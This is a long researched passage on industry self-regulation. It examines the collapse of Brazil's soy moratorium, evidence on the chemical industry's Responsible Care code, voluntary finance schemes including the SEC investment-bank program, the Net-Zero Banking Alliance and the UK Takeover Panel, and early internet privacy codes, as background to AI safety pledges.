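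After the ruling, ABIOVE spoke of the moratorium in the past tense, and the Mato Grosso growers promised to fight any successor, according to Sá Pessoa's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium* (2026). The campaign group Mighty Earth called on companies to act now that the legal doubt had gone. Garattoni's *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* still described the agreement as abandoned on November 30, 2026.

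Rausch and colleagues expect the end of the moratorium to cause 1.4 million hectares of extra deforestation over the next decade, give or take 0.67 million. They projected this from the moratorium's past effect, and it's too early to check it. Most of the traders still have unilateral public commitments to reduce deforestation, but without shared monitoring each company decides how to check its suppliers.

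The moratorium is strong evidence that an organized counterparty is not enough to make self-regulation hold. Its terms may have contributed to the failure, since a company could leave within weeks and owe nothing. A contract like the Bangladesh Accord might have kept the traders in longer, but they could still have refused to renew it once the tax law made taking part too expensive. Danish unions have also lost when Parliament stepped in.

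Foreign governments can oppose such laws. In June 2026 the Office of the United States Trade Representative cited Mato Grosso's law in its case for a 25% tariff on Brazil. But the tariff would fall on exporters in general, not on the traders who left.

Rausch and colleagues want the Brazilian government to publish a list of properties with no deforestation since 2008, as a 2023 decree already allows. Any buyer could then use the list without coordinating with its competitors, which might weaken the cartel argument. The soy industry prefers stronger enforcement of existing law. Its model is a protocol that federal prosecutors run, so far only in the state of Pará, under which each company hires auditors to check a sample of its purchases.

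## Did the chemical industry's own code make its plants cleaner or safer?

After the soy moratorium ended, each trader had only the promises it had written for itself. The American chemical industry's code, Responsible Care, was more ambitious because a whole industry adopted one set of promises and made them a condition of membership in its trade association. But nobody outside the association could enforce them. American law requires factories to report their toxic releases, so researchers have been able to compare members' plants with other firms' plants, which is rarely possible for a code that an industry writes itself.

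### Why the industry wrote a code

On December 3, 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and a cloud of poisonous gas escaped. Estimates of the death toll range from about 2,000 to 20,000. Americans already distrusted the industry, and the share with a favorable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to King and Lenox.

The industry's reputation also hurt companies with good records. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) describes a survey by Dow's Canadian company of people at different distances from its plants. People within six kilometers had opinions about Dow itself. Those farther away judged Dow by the reputation of the whole industry, so its own good conduct made little difference to them.

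The code began in Canada, where the industry's trade association wrote a one-page statement of policy in 1979. Several members balked at signing it because their lawyers feared that after an accident a judge might use it to decide whether the company had taken enough care. Members dropped their objections after the Bhopal disaster, and in 1984 the association made the statement a condition of membership. The American association, then the Chemical Manufacturers Association and now the American Chemistry Council, adopted its own version in October 1989.

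Both associations hoped to avoid new laws. Canadian executives had watched regulations multiply in the United States and wanted to prevent that at home. American executives said at the time that if they didn't clean up, the government would do it for them, according to *Corporate Self-Regulation*, a memoir by Partridge, a member of their association's advisory panel.

### Promises without numbers

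The American code had ten guiding principles and six sets of management practices, with more than 100 practices in all. The sets covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, employees' health and safety, distribution, and "product stewardship", which means taking responsibility for a chemical after it leaves the plant.

None of the codes set a level of emissions. The pollution code required "ongoing" reductions in waste, first by producing less of it, then by recycling and finally by treatment. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. The code was shallow, in the sense Downs and colleagues use for treaties, because a company could comply fully and hardly change its emissions.

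At first, a member that fell behind had little to fear. According to Nash, the association set no deadline, and only a consultant who compiled the industry's totals knew how each company was doing. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied on embarrassment, since chief executives had to sign their company's self-assessment and regularly met their peers.

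The association increased the pressure in 1996, when it gave members until the end of 1999 to adopt every practice and began disclosing the names of slow companies to a committee of its board. Board and staff members contacted these companies, and some of the companies reportedly resigned from the association. In June 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and send them the ranking. By then about half had gone through the voluntary outside verification, but each company owned its report and decided who could read it.

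The Canadian association went further and asked one company to leave for neglecting public outreach. But Tioxide, another member, received the largest penalty that Canada had ever imposed under federal environmental law. Moffet and colleagues explain that keeping an offender damages the code's credibility, but expelling it ends the association's influence over a company whose next accident will still hurt the whole industry's reputation.

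### A panel that could only advise

The American association chose the members of its Public Advisory Panel, set the agenda and picked the speakers. The panel had no research budget. Partridge joined the panel in 1994 and admired many of the plants and managers he saw. He thought some executives were more committed to the code than the association's officers were.

The panel complained mainly about lobbying. Its members had heard from outside sources that, after the Republicans won Congress in 1994, industry officials met privately with congressional leaders and practically wrote the leaders' revision of the Clean Water Act. The panel raised the issue with the association every year. From 1997 the association held fewer and shorter meetings, and it increasingly presented policies it had already settled. In December 2000 it told the members the panel would close, and they met for the last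 time in June 2001.

Partridge suspects the association had been waiting for the presidential election result, because a friendlier government would make the panel less useful. The timing fits, but he has no other evidence.

Panels had more influence while associations were still writing their codes. In Canada each code went through an average of six or seven drafts with the national panel. Gunningham (1994) reports in *Policing Pollution*, a study of the Australian and American versions, that the Australian industry had not yet rejected any of its panel's views. That influence affected what companies promised but gave the panels no power over companies that broke their promises.

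### Members and non-members

King and Lenox used the government's Toxics Release Inventory to test whether members of Responsible Care became cleaner. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Membership rose from 130 of these firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. The members were mostly large companies and owned about a third of the plants.

Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, King and Lenox weighted each pound of pollution by the chemical released. Across 246 chemicals, they gave more weight to those with lower legal thresholds for reporting spills. The threshold was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

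Larger plants and plants that make certain products also pollute more, so King and Lenox estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally release in each year and each narrow branch of the industry. They scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that amount, then averaged the scores of each firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight. A firm improved if its score fell from one year to the next.

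Members' scores improved more slowly than non-members'. The gap was small but statistically significant, at 0.045 a year on a scale where one unit is roughly the typical spread among comparable plants. Comparing individual plants instead of firms gave a gap of 0.021, also significant.

A stricter test compared each firm with its own record at other times, which removes any lasting difference between firms. The gap in improvement between members and other firms was then no longer statistically significant, but this test relies only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The results are good evidence that members did not improve faster than other firms, but only weak evidence that they improved more slowly.

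Total weighted releases across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than two.

### Opportunism or peer pressure?

King and Lenox tested economists' warnings about adverse selection and moral hazard against the view that peer pressure and shared norms can substitute for penalties. If that view were right, members should have improved faster than non-members, since the worst polluters had the most to learn.

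The results fit the economists' theory better. The code had attracted the dirtier firms, and its meetings and workshops did not speed up progress. King and Lenox conclude that these informal pressures existed but were too weak to overcome opportunism.

They also suggest why chemical companies might behave differently from fishermen, who have often managed a shared resource well. Fishermen who overfish soon have fewer fish to catch. A chemical company that pollutes a river loses money only if people notice and blame the industry, so its trade association can protect its members by changing what people think. This is a serious weakness in any code a trade association writes to repair its members' reputation.

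King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their releases more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. They also acknowledge that the code may have made non-members more conspicuous and pushed them to improve, in which case comparing the two groups would understate the code's benefits. And toxic releases are only one of the subjects the code covers.

The industry's own figures make the code look much more successful. Moffet and colleagues report that Canadian members cut their total emissions, not counting carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999, while their output grew. The American association claimed a cut of more than 29% in the five years to 1993. Neither figure shows what would have happened without the code. In Canada, compulsory reporting, government programs and legal limits on some chemicals also helped. Moffet and colleagues still credit the code with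 spreading the cuts to all members, not just a few leaders. That is plausible because the Canadian version had stricter outside checks, but their study had no comparison group of non-members.

### Whom a code attracts

If the lack of penalties drew polluters into Responsible Care, a code that expels members should attract cleaner firms. Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programs, using a sample of more than 4,000 firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting firms tended to join at least one program, and cleaner firms tended to join another. The programs that avoided attracting polluters had expelled members for breaking the rules, while the less successful ones had not. Lenox offers expulsion only as a likely explanation. There were only four programs, and they differed in other ways.

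Nash describes how expulsion worked among chemical distributors. Their association launched its own code in 1991 and suspended several members the following year for missing the first self-assessment deadline. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier. It later expelled nine more for refusing an on-site audit.

The distributors were tougher than the manufacturers partly because Responsible Care required manufacturers to check the companies that handled their products. Gunningham reports that Dow audited new customers before supplying them with hazardous materials and that many large manufacturers dealt only with firms that could show a satisfactory record. Nash describes a study in which all 16 mid-sized manufacturers had set up audits of their carriers.

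Later, 18 manufacturers paid for a further inspection of distributors that handled especially dangerous chemicals. Inspectors described how workers actually unloaded trucks, for example, whereas an ordinary verification might confirm that the distributor had a written procedure for it.

Manufacturers met all four tests of a counterparty with their distributors. They had a stake in the distributors' conduct, could inspect it, and each could decide to withdraw its business. Nobody held the same power over the manufacturers' own plants. The result supports the idea that enforcement depends on a counterparty, but shows that the counterparty can be another company.

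### Fewer accidents but more pollution

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, reexamined emissions using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of joining from existing differences between firms that join and firms that don't, they used facts that help predict membership but should not directly affect a plant's pollution, such as whether its owner had belonged to the association before the code existed.

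They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the study were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year on average, so the increase offset almost four years of progress. King and Lenox had found, at worst, slower improvement, but this result suggests that joining made plants dirtier than they would otherwise have been.

The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in the hospital. They estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%.

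The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* The estimated benefit therefore depends on how many accidents members would have had without the code. The main method estimates 4.31 a year per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants.

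The law already required firms to cut hazardous air pollutants, so a firm that released a lot of them could join the code at little extra cost. The researchers therefore used the share of these pollutants in a firm's releases to predict whether it would join. They argue that this share should not affect accidents except through joining the code, because equipment that cleans exhaust gases doesn't prevent falls or explosions.

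But one set of estimates is inconsistent. Without the code, the method predicts 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants, but 6.70 accidents that involved process safety or breaches of rules related to the code. The second figure can't be higher, because it covers only some of the accidents in the first. The effect on fatal accidents was not statistically significant.

A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the code, found a reduction of 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants, or nearly 30% of the members' actual rate. This is the safer estimate to rely on, although it may be too low if members' plants were more dangerous in ways the data don't record.

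### Who pays for an accident

A company has good reason to prevent accidents even if nobody enforces its promises. An accident in the chemical industry causes about $26 million of property damage on average, according to studies that Finger and Gamper-Rabindran cite. If the code prevents 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants, it saves an average of about $172,000 in property damage per plant each year, not counting lawsuits and insurance.

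The code could reduce accidents fairly cheaply, because much of accident prevention depends on managers paying attention and correcting mistakes. It required plants to audit their own safety and chief executives to sign annual reports. Executives from leading companies pressed the laggards to improve at quarterly regional meetings. Workers also had good reason to cooperate, because they were the most likely to get hurt.

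Cutting emissions usually means buying equipment or redesigning a process. The law did not limit many of the chemicals on the government's list, so a company might save nothing by releasing less of them. Most of the benefit went to people living near the plant. If new equipment costs $1 million and saves the company $200,000 in waste and materials, the company loses $800,000 by installing it, even if the neighbors gain $5 million.

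Accidents are harder to hide than routine emissions, and one company's accident can damage the rest of the industry. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that this spillover grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after companies formed Responsible Care. Companies therefore had a reason to press one another on safety. But the code also seems to have protected members' reputations during years when they were cutting toxic releases no faster than other firms.

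These results are evidence that a unilateral code can improve conduct without an organized counterparty when keeping the promise saves the company money. They give much less reason to expect improvement when the benefits go to other people.

### What outside certification changed

In September 1999 Ford and General Motors, both customers of the chemical industry, announced that their main suppliers would need certification under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The chemical association tried to persuade the carmakers that its own code was at least equivalent, but Ford insisted on an independent audit.

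The association made outside certification mandatory in 2005. In the Tuck School of Business article, Andrew King writes that the industry at first resisted his and Lenox's findings, but then changed the program's leadership, brought in outside verification and designed a system for disciplining members. According to a federal report he cites, their research played a direct role in these changes. The carmakers' demands probably mattered too, since these customers could take their business elsewhere.

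King also reports signs of improvement, as members had become more likely to run environmental management systems that were reducing their generation of toxic chemicals. But he and his colleagues published that result in 2005, the year certification became mandatory, so it can hardly reflect the effect of that requirement.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic tested the certification requirement in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*. They followed 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared how the frequency and severity of accidents changed after 2005 at members' plants and at other plants. They found no statistically significant effect.

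Auditors may have added little because companies already had their own reasons to prevent accidents. Serious accidents are also rare, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect. Certification might matter more for emissions, where companies have less reason to act without supervision, but studying accidents can't show whether it does.

### Giving outsiders more than a seat

Gunningham argued in 1994 that audits would not be enough. He welcomed outside checks because companies were in effect assessing their own performance, but he thought that exposing a poor record would work mainly on large companies with well-known names. Many of the worst offenders were small firms that the public had never heard of.

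Stricter rules could also drive members away. The association of Australian specialty chemical makers had already left the program, partly because of the cost and partly because members feared having to disclose commercial information. Gunningham argued that large companies might be willing to pay their share, but only if they could be confident that their competitors were paying too.

He also doubted that a trade association could both lobby for its members and police them. The Australian association's code promised openness, but the association had resisted rules that would have given workers detailed information about hazardous substances. An American environmental official made the same complaint about the industry's lobbying in Washington.

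Gunningham proposed combining the code with law, along the lines of Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism. The government would set minimum standards for every chemical company, including those outside the code. Members could choose how to meet them, subject to independent audits and government oversight, and inspectors could spend most of their time on nonmembers. Residents would have a legal right to information about nearby plants, and outsiders would have wider standing to go to court. A separate body would run the code.

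One objection is that regulators may trust members too much. Canadian environmental advocates raised this concern with Moffet and colleagues, citing Tioxide as proof that a company that had signed up to the code could still break the law. Gunningham accepted that regulatory capture was a risk but thought that audits, public information and a readiness to prosecute could contain it. King and Lenox also concluded that punishment should come from well-informed outsiders, such as regulators, independent certifiers, campaign groups or the press.

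The American industry adopted only part of this program. It accepted outside audits, but the American Chemistry Council still runs Responsible Care, which it requires its members to follow, while lobbying for them. The code has lasted more than 35 years and spread to about 60 countries, although many national associations did not require members to adopt it when Moffet and colleagues reviewed it. Its rules have become stricter without a union or campaign group negotiating them, but people who live near a member's plant still cannot enforce them under the code.

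## Which codes in finance lasted, and which collapsed?

Banks, lenders and investors depend on one another every day, so others may refuse to deal with a financial firm that breaks a promise. People who live near a chemical plant can't put the same pressure on its owner, because they have no business with it to take elsewhere. The threat of losing business helped sustain one voluntary code in London for 38 years. Two other voluntary schemes in finance lasted about four years each.

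| | US supervision of investment banks | Net-Zero Banking Alliance | UK Takeover Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years without legal force | 2004–2008 | 2021–2025 | 1968–2006 |
| Who wrote the rules | A government agency | Member banks, with United Nations backing | London's banks, investors and Stock Exchange |
| Who could punish a firm | The agency, though the firm could leave | At most, the alliance itself | The Stock Exchange, trade associations and a ministry |
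| What strained it | The mortgage crisis | American politics and fear of antitrust lawsuits | Bidders and directors who ignored the rules |
| What happened | It closed after the banks failed, found a buyer or changed regulator | Members left, and the rest voted to close it | It gained legal powers and still operates |

### Supervision by consent

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American stock markets and brokerages, but in the early 2000s it had no authority over the parent companies of the largest brokerages. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, explained in May 2008 that no law required an investment bank's parent company to measure its capital or keep a cash reserve for the whole group. The SEC therefore created a voluntary scheme in 2004, the Consolidated Supervised Entities program. The five largest investment banks joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers,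 Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

This was not strictly self-regulation, because the SEC, a public agency, wrote the terms. But the banks could refuse them, so the SEC had little more power to compel compliance than a trade association has over its members.

The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) describes the bargain. A bank's brokerage could use mathematical models to calculate the capital it needed, instead of the fixed ratios that applied to other brokerages. In return, the parent company opened its books to SEC inspectors and reported regularly on its finances. It calculated a capital ratio under the Basel standards, which international banking regulators had agreed on, and had to notify the SEC if the ratio was likely to fall below 10%. It also had to hold enough ready money to survive a year without unsecured loans.

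The banks also had reason to join because the European Union was about to restrict American securities firms that had no supervisor for the whole group. A bank that left the program would have lost the easier capital rule and might have faced limits on its European business.

In the week of March 10, 2008, rumors spread that Bear Stearns was running out of money. Its lenders stopped renewing their loans, even those backed by good collateral. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York provided emergency funding on March 14, and two days later JP Morgan agreed to buy the bank.

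Bear Stearns met the program's capital and liquidity requirements throughout. The program set no limit on borrowing, and the bank's assets were about 33 times its capital, so a fall of roughly 3% in their value would have wiped the capital out. SEC staff knew that the bank's mortgage holdings had exceeded its internal limits, but they did not make it reduce the holdings. They also knew that its risk managers were short-staffed and at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities.

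A finance professor hired by the SEC's inspector general found no sign that SEC staff had pressed Bear Stearns to raise more capital before March 2008. In his view, they acted as if they had no mandate to do so while the bank's capital ratio stayed above 10%. The SEC had also admitted four of the five banks to its supervision program before it finished inspecting them.

SEC staff rejected much of this. They complained that the auditors had not interviewed the division's senior managers and that the professor had spent only three hours with them. They argued that Bear Stearns had suffered a run that no international standard anticipated, and compared their rules to a ten-foot levee facing a fifteen-foot storm surge. They also pointed out that the 10% ratio was not strictly a requirement, because a bank that fell below it had to report this but had not necessarily broken a rule. This correction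 may be fair, but it also means that the banks had promised less than the inspector general assumed.

The audit did not claim that weak supervision caused the collapse. Cox went further in the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), published on September 26, as the program was ending. He said the crisis had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work", and that the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the program. By then Lehman Brothers had announced its bankruptcy and Merrill Lynch had agreed to be sold. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were about to become bank holding companies, which would put them under mandatory Federal Reserve supervision.

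Cox's explanation is plausible, since officials have a reason not to press a bank hard when they know it can withdraw. But compulsory supervision did not save IndyMac, which failed the same year. Cox told the inspector general that risk models throughout American banking had left out a mortgage collapse on that scale. With legal power, the SEC could have demanded more of Bear Stearns, but only if its staff had seen the need.

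### A climate pledge that banks could drop

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 under the United Nations Environment Programme's finance initiative. Its members pledged to align their lending and investment with net-zero emissions by 2050, meaning that people would add no more greenhouse gas to the atmosphere than they remove. At its peak the alliance had nearly 150 members with more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

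Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025) reports that some American lawmakers alleged that membership in the alliance broke antitrust law. Brazil's soy traders faced a similar accusation. Major banks began leaving the alliance in late 2024 because they feared lawsuits, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025). The departures continued after Donald Trump, who had campaigned for more oil and gas production, returned to the White House in January 2025. American banks left first, followed by Canadian banks and then banks elsewhere (ESG Dive, 2025).

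A small chance of a large lawsuit can outweigh the benefits of membership. Suppose that membership in the alliance brings a bank $20 million of goodwill but also a 5% chance of $1 billion in damages and legal costs. The expected cost is $50 million, so the bank leaves. The threat of expulsion would not keep it in, because it can keep its climate targets after leaving and lose only the goodwill that comes with membership.

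The alliance tried to keep its members by asking less of them. In April 2025 it published guidance that gave banks more flexibility over their climate targets, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). It also dropped the requirement that every member align its business with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. These changes did little to reduce the legal risk of membership, and prominent banks continued to leave.

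At the end of August the alliance suspended its activities and asked its remaining members to vote on replacing the alliance with guidance (Grogan-Fenn 2025, *Zeroing Out*). During the vote, UNEP FI (2025) urged banks to "remain steadfast" in their commitments. The members approved the change, and the alliance closed on October 3. Its guidance is still public, but no bank has to follow it.

Campaigners had a stake in the pledge and could see when a bank left the alliance, but they had no obvious way to punish it for leaving. Greenpeace could threaten soy traders because a few large European buyers could refuse their shipments. A bank instead has millions of scattered depositors, who face the collective action problem Olson described, and corporate clients that may include oil companies. Gayle (2025) reports in *Banking industry’s net zero alliance shuts down amid faltering climate commitments*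 that campaigners for sustainable investment had mixed reactions to the alliance's closure.

Large investors had more power, since they could have voted against a bank's directors or sold its shares. But asset managers were under pressure too, and many of the investors best placed to defend the banks' pledge were retreating from a similar one. BlackRock, the largest asset manager, left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in January 2025, and the initiative suspended its activities soon afterwards.

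Singapore's three local banks said they would continue with their net-zero plans after the alliance ended. But TPI Centre's *Global banks stall on climate action despite net zero promises, report finds* (2025), which the London School of Economics published less than three weeks after the closure, found that banks had made little progress on climate change or had weakened their action. None of the banks it assessed had committed to end all business dedicated to new oil and gas fields and new coal capacity, and about 61% had no policy to encourage high-emitting clients to change. The assessment can't show what the banks would have done without the alliance, but it suggests that many had given up little to be members.

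### Takeover rules without a law

In a hostile takeover, a bidder offers to buy a company's shares directly from its shareholders against the directors' wishes. The directors may lose their jobs, so they have a reason to block the offer even if shareholders would gain from it. Armour and Skeel (2006) explain in *Who Writes the Rules for Hostile Takeovers, and Why?* how financial firms in the City of London, the capital's business district, came to write the British rules.

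In 1958 the board of British Aluminium rejected a bid without telling its shareholders and agreed to issue a one-third stake in new shares to a friendlier American company. Pension funds, insurers and other institutional investors were outraged. Fourteen City institutions tried to rescue the board by offering to buy half of any shareholder's stake if the shareholder kept the rest until the hostile bid lapsed. The big investors sold to the hostile bidder instead.

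The following year a committee convened by the Bank of England published the Notes, a set of principles under which shareholders should decide whether to sell and nobody should interfere with the market in shares. The committee's members came from banks, institutional investors and the Stock Exchange. They acted partly because they feared that Parliament would otherwise legislate.

The Notes had no enforcer. In 1967 the board of Metal Industries issued new shares to its preferred bidder after a rival had gained control, much as British Aluminium's directors had done. *The Economist* called the Notes "a dead letter".

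In March 1968 the City replaced its earlier takeover rules with a more detailed Takeover Code and a nine-member Takeover Panel to apply it. The Panel handled 575 cases in its first year but struggled to control the largest bids. When it censured share deals during the takeover battle for the tobacco company Gallaher, *The Times* reported that the broker Cazenove was "unshaken". The government warned that it would legislate unless the Panel improved.

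### Exclusion from the City

In 1969 the City gave the Panel a full-time staff, an appeal committee and, most importantly, sanctions. The Stock Exchange could suspend or cancel a company's listing. The trade associations for banks, brokers, insurers and investment funds agreed to discipline their members at the Panel's request, and could expel them. The Panel had no statutory powers of its own, but the Board of Trade, a government ministry, could support it by acting against the share dealers the ministry licensed.

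The threat to advisers made the Panel's rulings effective even against people it could not punish directly. Suppose a bidder who lives abroad, beyond the reach of British penalties, would gain £10 million by breaking the Code. The bidder's bank stands to earn £1 million from the bid but makes £20 million a year from other City business. The bank will refuse to help rather than risk that business, and without a bank the bidder will find it hard to complete the deal.

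This did not always work. In 1980 the Panel ruled that James Raper and his associates had to make an offer for the whole of the company St. Piran, but Raper, who was based in Hong Kong, defied the ruling.

Institutional investors had good reason to support the Panel. They owned shares in the companies that received bids, and the Code gave them the final say on whether to sell. Merchant banks, which advised on takeovers, needed those investors to buy the shares the banks issued for other clients. Company directors had the most to lose from the rules, but their main representative bodies took no part in the principal discussions of the Notes.

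The Code also became stricter. From 1972 anyone who acquired 40% of a company's shares had to make an offer for the rest, and in 1974 the Panel lowered the threshold to 30%. The rule stopped buyers from taking control without giving small shareholders a chance to sell. It was costly for bidders, who had to find the money for the whole company.

Armour and Skeel's figures for 1990 to 2005 suggest that companies generally accepted the Panel's authority. Only two of 187 hostile bids in Britain led to litigation, compared with 106 of 312 in the United States. The difference partly reflects British rules against using lawsuits to frustrate a bid. British courts also helped by declining to overturn the Panel's decisions during a takeover.

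### Why the Panel gained legal powers

The Panel gained legal powers because of a 2004 European Union directive, not because its voluntary system had failed. The directive required each member state to have an authority to supervise takeovers, so Britain had to recognize the Panel in law. According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006), the Panel would keep considerable autonomy over its own constitution and appointments.

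The Takeover Panel's *PCP 2005/5* (2005) listed what the Panel wanted to preserve, including its independence, its relationship with the firms it regulated and a low risk of tactical lawsuits during bids. The new law largely preserved these. The Panel can now ask a court to enforce its rulings, but a breach of the Code doesn't invalidate a deal or allow the other side to sue for damages.

The Panel's long history before 2006 is therefore good evidence that a code can last without a statute. It is weaker evidence that an industry can police itself alone, because the government repeatedly threatened to take over and the Panel relied on a ministry for one of its sanctions.

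### Why the Panel outlasted the other two

The Panel's enforcers profited from enforcing its rules, because an investor that helped stop a board from blocking a bid could sell its own shares at a higher price. A bank that defended the climate alliance's terms would have borne the cost itself, while most of the benefit went to the rest of the world. Institutional investors met all four tests of a counterparty in their dealings with company directors. They also helped write the rules, so the Panel looks more like one group of firms imposing rules on another than an industry restraining itself.

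Breaches of the Takeover Code were also easy to detect. A contested bid normally has a losing side, which can complain to the Panel within hours. Bear Stearns' risks, by contrast, were visible mainly to the bank and to SEC staff, who did not act on them. Outsiders also struggle to judge a bank's lending, because a loan to an oil company might pay for a new field or a wind farm.

Leaving also had much worse consequences in London. A broker that lost its place in the City lost its business, whereas a bank that quit the climate alliance could carry on as before. Leaving the SEC program would have had some disadvantages for the investment banks, but it would also have freed them from the only supervisor that oversaw each bank's whole corporate group.

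Finally, British ministers wanted the Panel to succeed so that they would not have to create a regulator. The Panel's strongest sanction was a collective refusal to do business with an offender, which can attract antitrust complaints when politicians dislike its purpose. A hostile government could probably have broken the Panel as easily as American politicians weakened the climate alliance.

### Were markets responsible instead?

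Arguably, markets rather than codes explain all three outcomes. Bear Stearns fell because lenders lost confidence in it, and a stricter program might not have prevented that. Banks joined the climate alliance when green pledges helped their business and left when the pledges became a liability. The Takeover Code, on this view, only recorded a change in who owned British companies. In the 1960s and early 1970s, British institutions held roughly twice the proportion of shares that American institutions did, so directors who defied them would have lost eventually. Investors had already sold their British Aluminium shares in 1959 without a code to help them.

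The argument explains the timing of Bear Stearns' collapse better than why the bank was so exposed. Its supervisors had seen its concentration in mortgages and high borrowing well before the run, and stronger rules could have reduced both. Markets are a weaker explanation for what happened to the climate alliance, because the immediate pressure came from politicians and the fear of lawsuits.

The British case is also a rough test of whether the power of institutional investors explains enforcement. They were already powerful in 1967, when Metal Industries' directors ignored the Notes, and their share of the market changed too little over the next two years to explain why the Panel became so much more effective. The main changes were that the Panel gained a professional staff and new sanctions. In August 1969, when the American company Leasco tried to abandon its bid for Robert Maxwell's Pergamon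 Press amid doubts about Pergamon's accounts, the Panel insisted on full disclosure and called for a government investigation, after which calls for a British SEC quieted.

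## What became of the technology industry's codes before the AI safety pledges?

London's takeover rules worked while ministers were ready to legislate, a threat that lasted for decades. American internet companies faced a similar threat around 2000, but it faded within about two years, and most of their privacy codes declined with it. Later schemes relied on other supports, including seats for human rights groups and, in Europe, a regulator.

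### Promises the government can enforce

American law gives a company's published promise some force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, and a company that breaks its own privacy policy may be deceiving its customers. The FTC can then ask a court to stop the practice and order compensation. But it generally can't make a company promise anything. *Privacy Online*, its May 2000 report to Congress, explained that the agency had no authority to require privacy policies outside the law on children's data.

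The deception rule gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make few of them and word them vaguely. If a company sells data about its visitors after promising not to, the FTC can take it to court. A company that made no such promise can sell the same data unless doing so breaks some other law. The first company can gain the same freedom by rewriting its policy, though only for data it collects from then on. The FTC relied on its power against deception when it opened an inquiry into AI companies in 2026.

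By 2000 the FTC had spent several years encouraging websites to regulate themselves. Its survey that year found only 20% of busy sites at least partly followed all four of its privacy principles: telling people about data collection, giving them a choice, letting them see their data and keeping it secure. Only 8% displayed a seal from a self-regulatory program. The FTC then asked Congress to pass an online privacy law.

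### The ad networks' code

Advertising networks place ads on many unrelated websites and can track a visitor from one to the next. In 1999 most visitors didn't know these companies existed and weren't their customers, so they had no business to take elsewhere. That November, eight networks announced the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) at an FTC workshop.

The NAI's code of 2000 promised that websites would tell visitors about the tracking and let them opt out. Members would not build profiles from identifiable data about people's sensitive medical or financial affairs. An independent body would check compliance, and if none was available within six months, members would undergo audits and publish the results.

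The Federal Trade Commission's *Online Profiling* (2000) praised the code and reported that its members made up over 90% of the industry by revenue. It still recommended legislation, because a voluntary code could not bind the other 10% or any member that later dropped out. Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented, objecting that his colleagues could not say who the other 10% were. He also feared that the prospect of a law would discourage companies from regulating themselves.

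Companies dropped out of the NAI only after a law had become less likely. In October 2001 the FTC's new chairman, Timothy Muris, promised 50% more resources for privacy, including for enforcing companies' existing promises, but thought it "too soon" to conclude that workable legislation was possible (Federal Trade Commission (2001)). The World Privacy Forum's *The National Advertising Initiative* used archived copies of the NAI's website to trace the group's membership, which fell from 12 in November 2000 to five a year later and two in 2002 and 2003. The NAI also created a class of associate members who did not have to follow the code, and by 2005 they outnumbered the full members.

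The NAI had lost seven members by about the time Muris spoke, so his speech can't explain most of the loss. The collapse of internet companies in those years probably explains some of it. One founding member, MatchLogic, belonged to Excite@Home, which went bankrupt in 2001. But the NAI revived around 2008, when the FTC took a new interest in online advertising. The group drafted new principles, asked for public comment for the first time and gained members. The FTC's changing interest accounts for both the decline and the revival.

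Ad networks also have less financial reason to keep a privacy code when a law is unlikely. Suppose a privacy law would cost them $500 million and following their code costs them $30 million. If the code lowers the chance of a law from 30% to 20%, it saves them $50 million on average and is worth keeping. If the chance has already fallen to 5%, the code can save them at most $25 million, and they do better to let it lapse.

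Enforcement lapsed along with membership. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011) found no evidence that the promised audits took place. TRUSTe, which handled complaints about NAI members, was itself an associate member for a year.

Other privacy codes of the period had similar histories. A group of companies that sold data for locating people disbanded in 2001, citing a new financial privacy law that, according to Gellman and Dixon, did not cover them. The Privacy Leadership Initiative, whose backers included IBM and Ford, announced a campaign costing at least $30 million and closed after about two years. The Better Business Bureau's privacy seal program attracted several hundred companies but stopped accepting applications in 2007.

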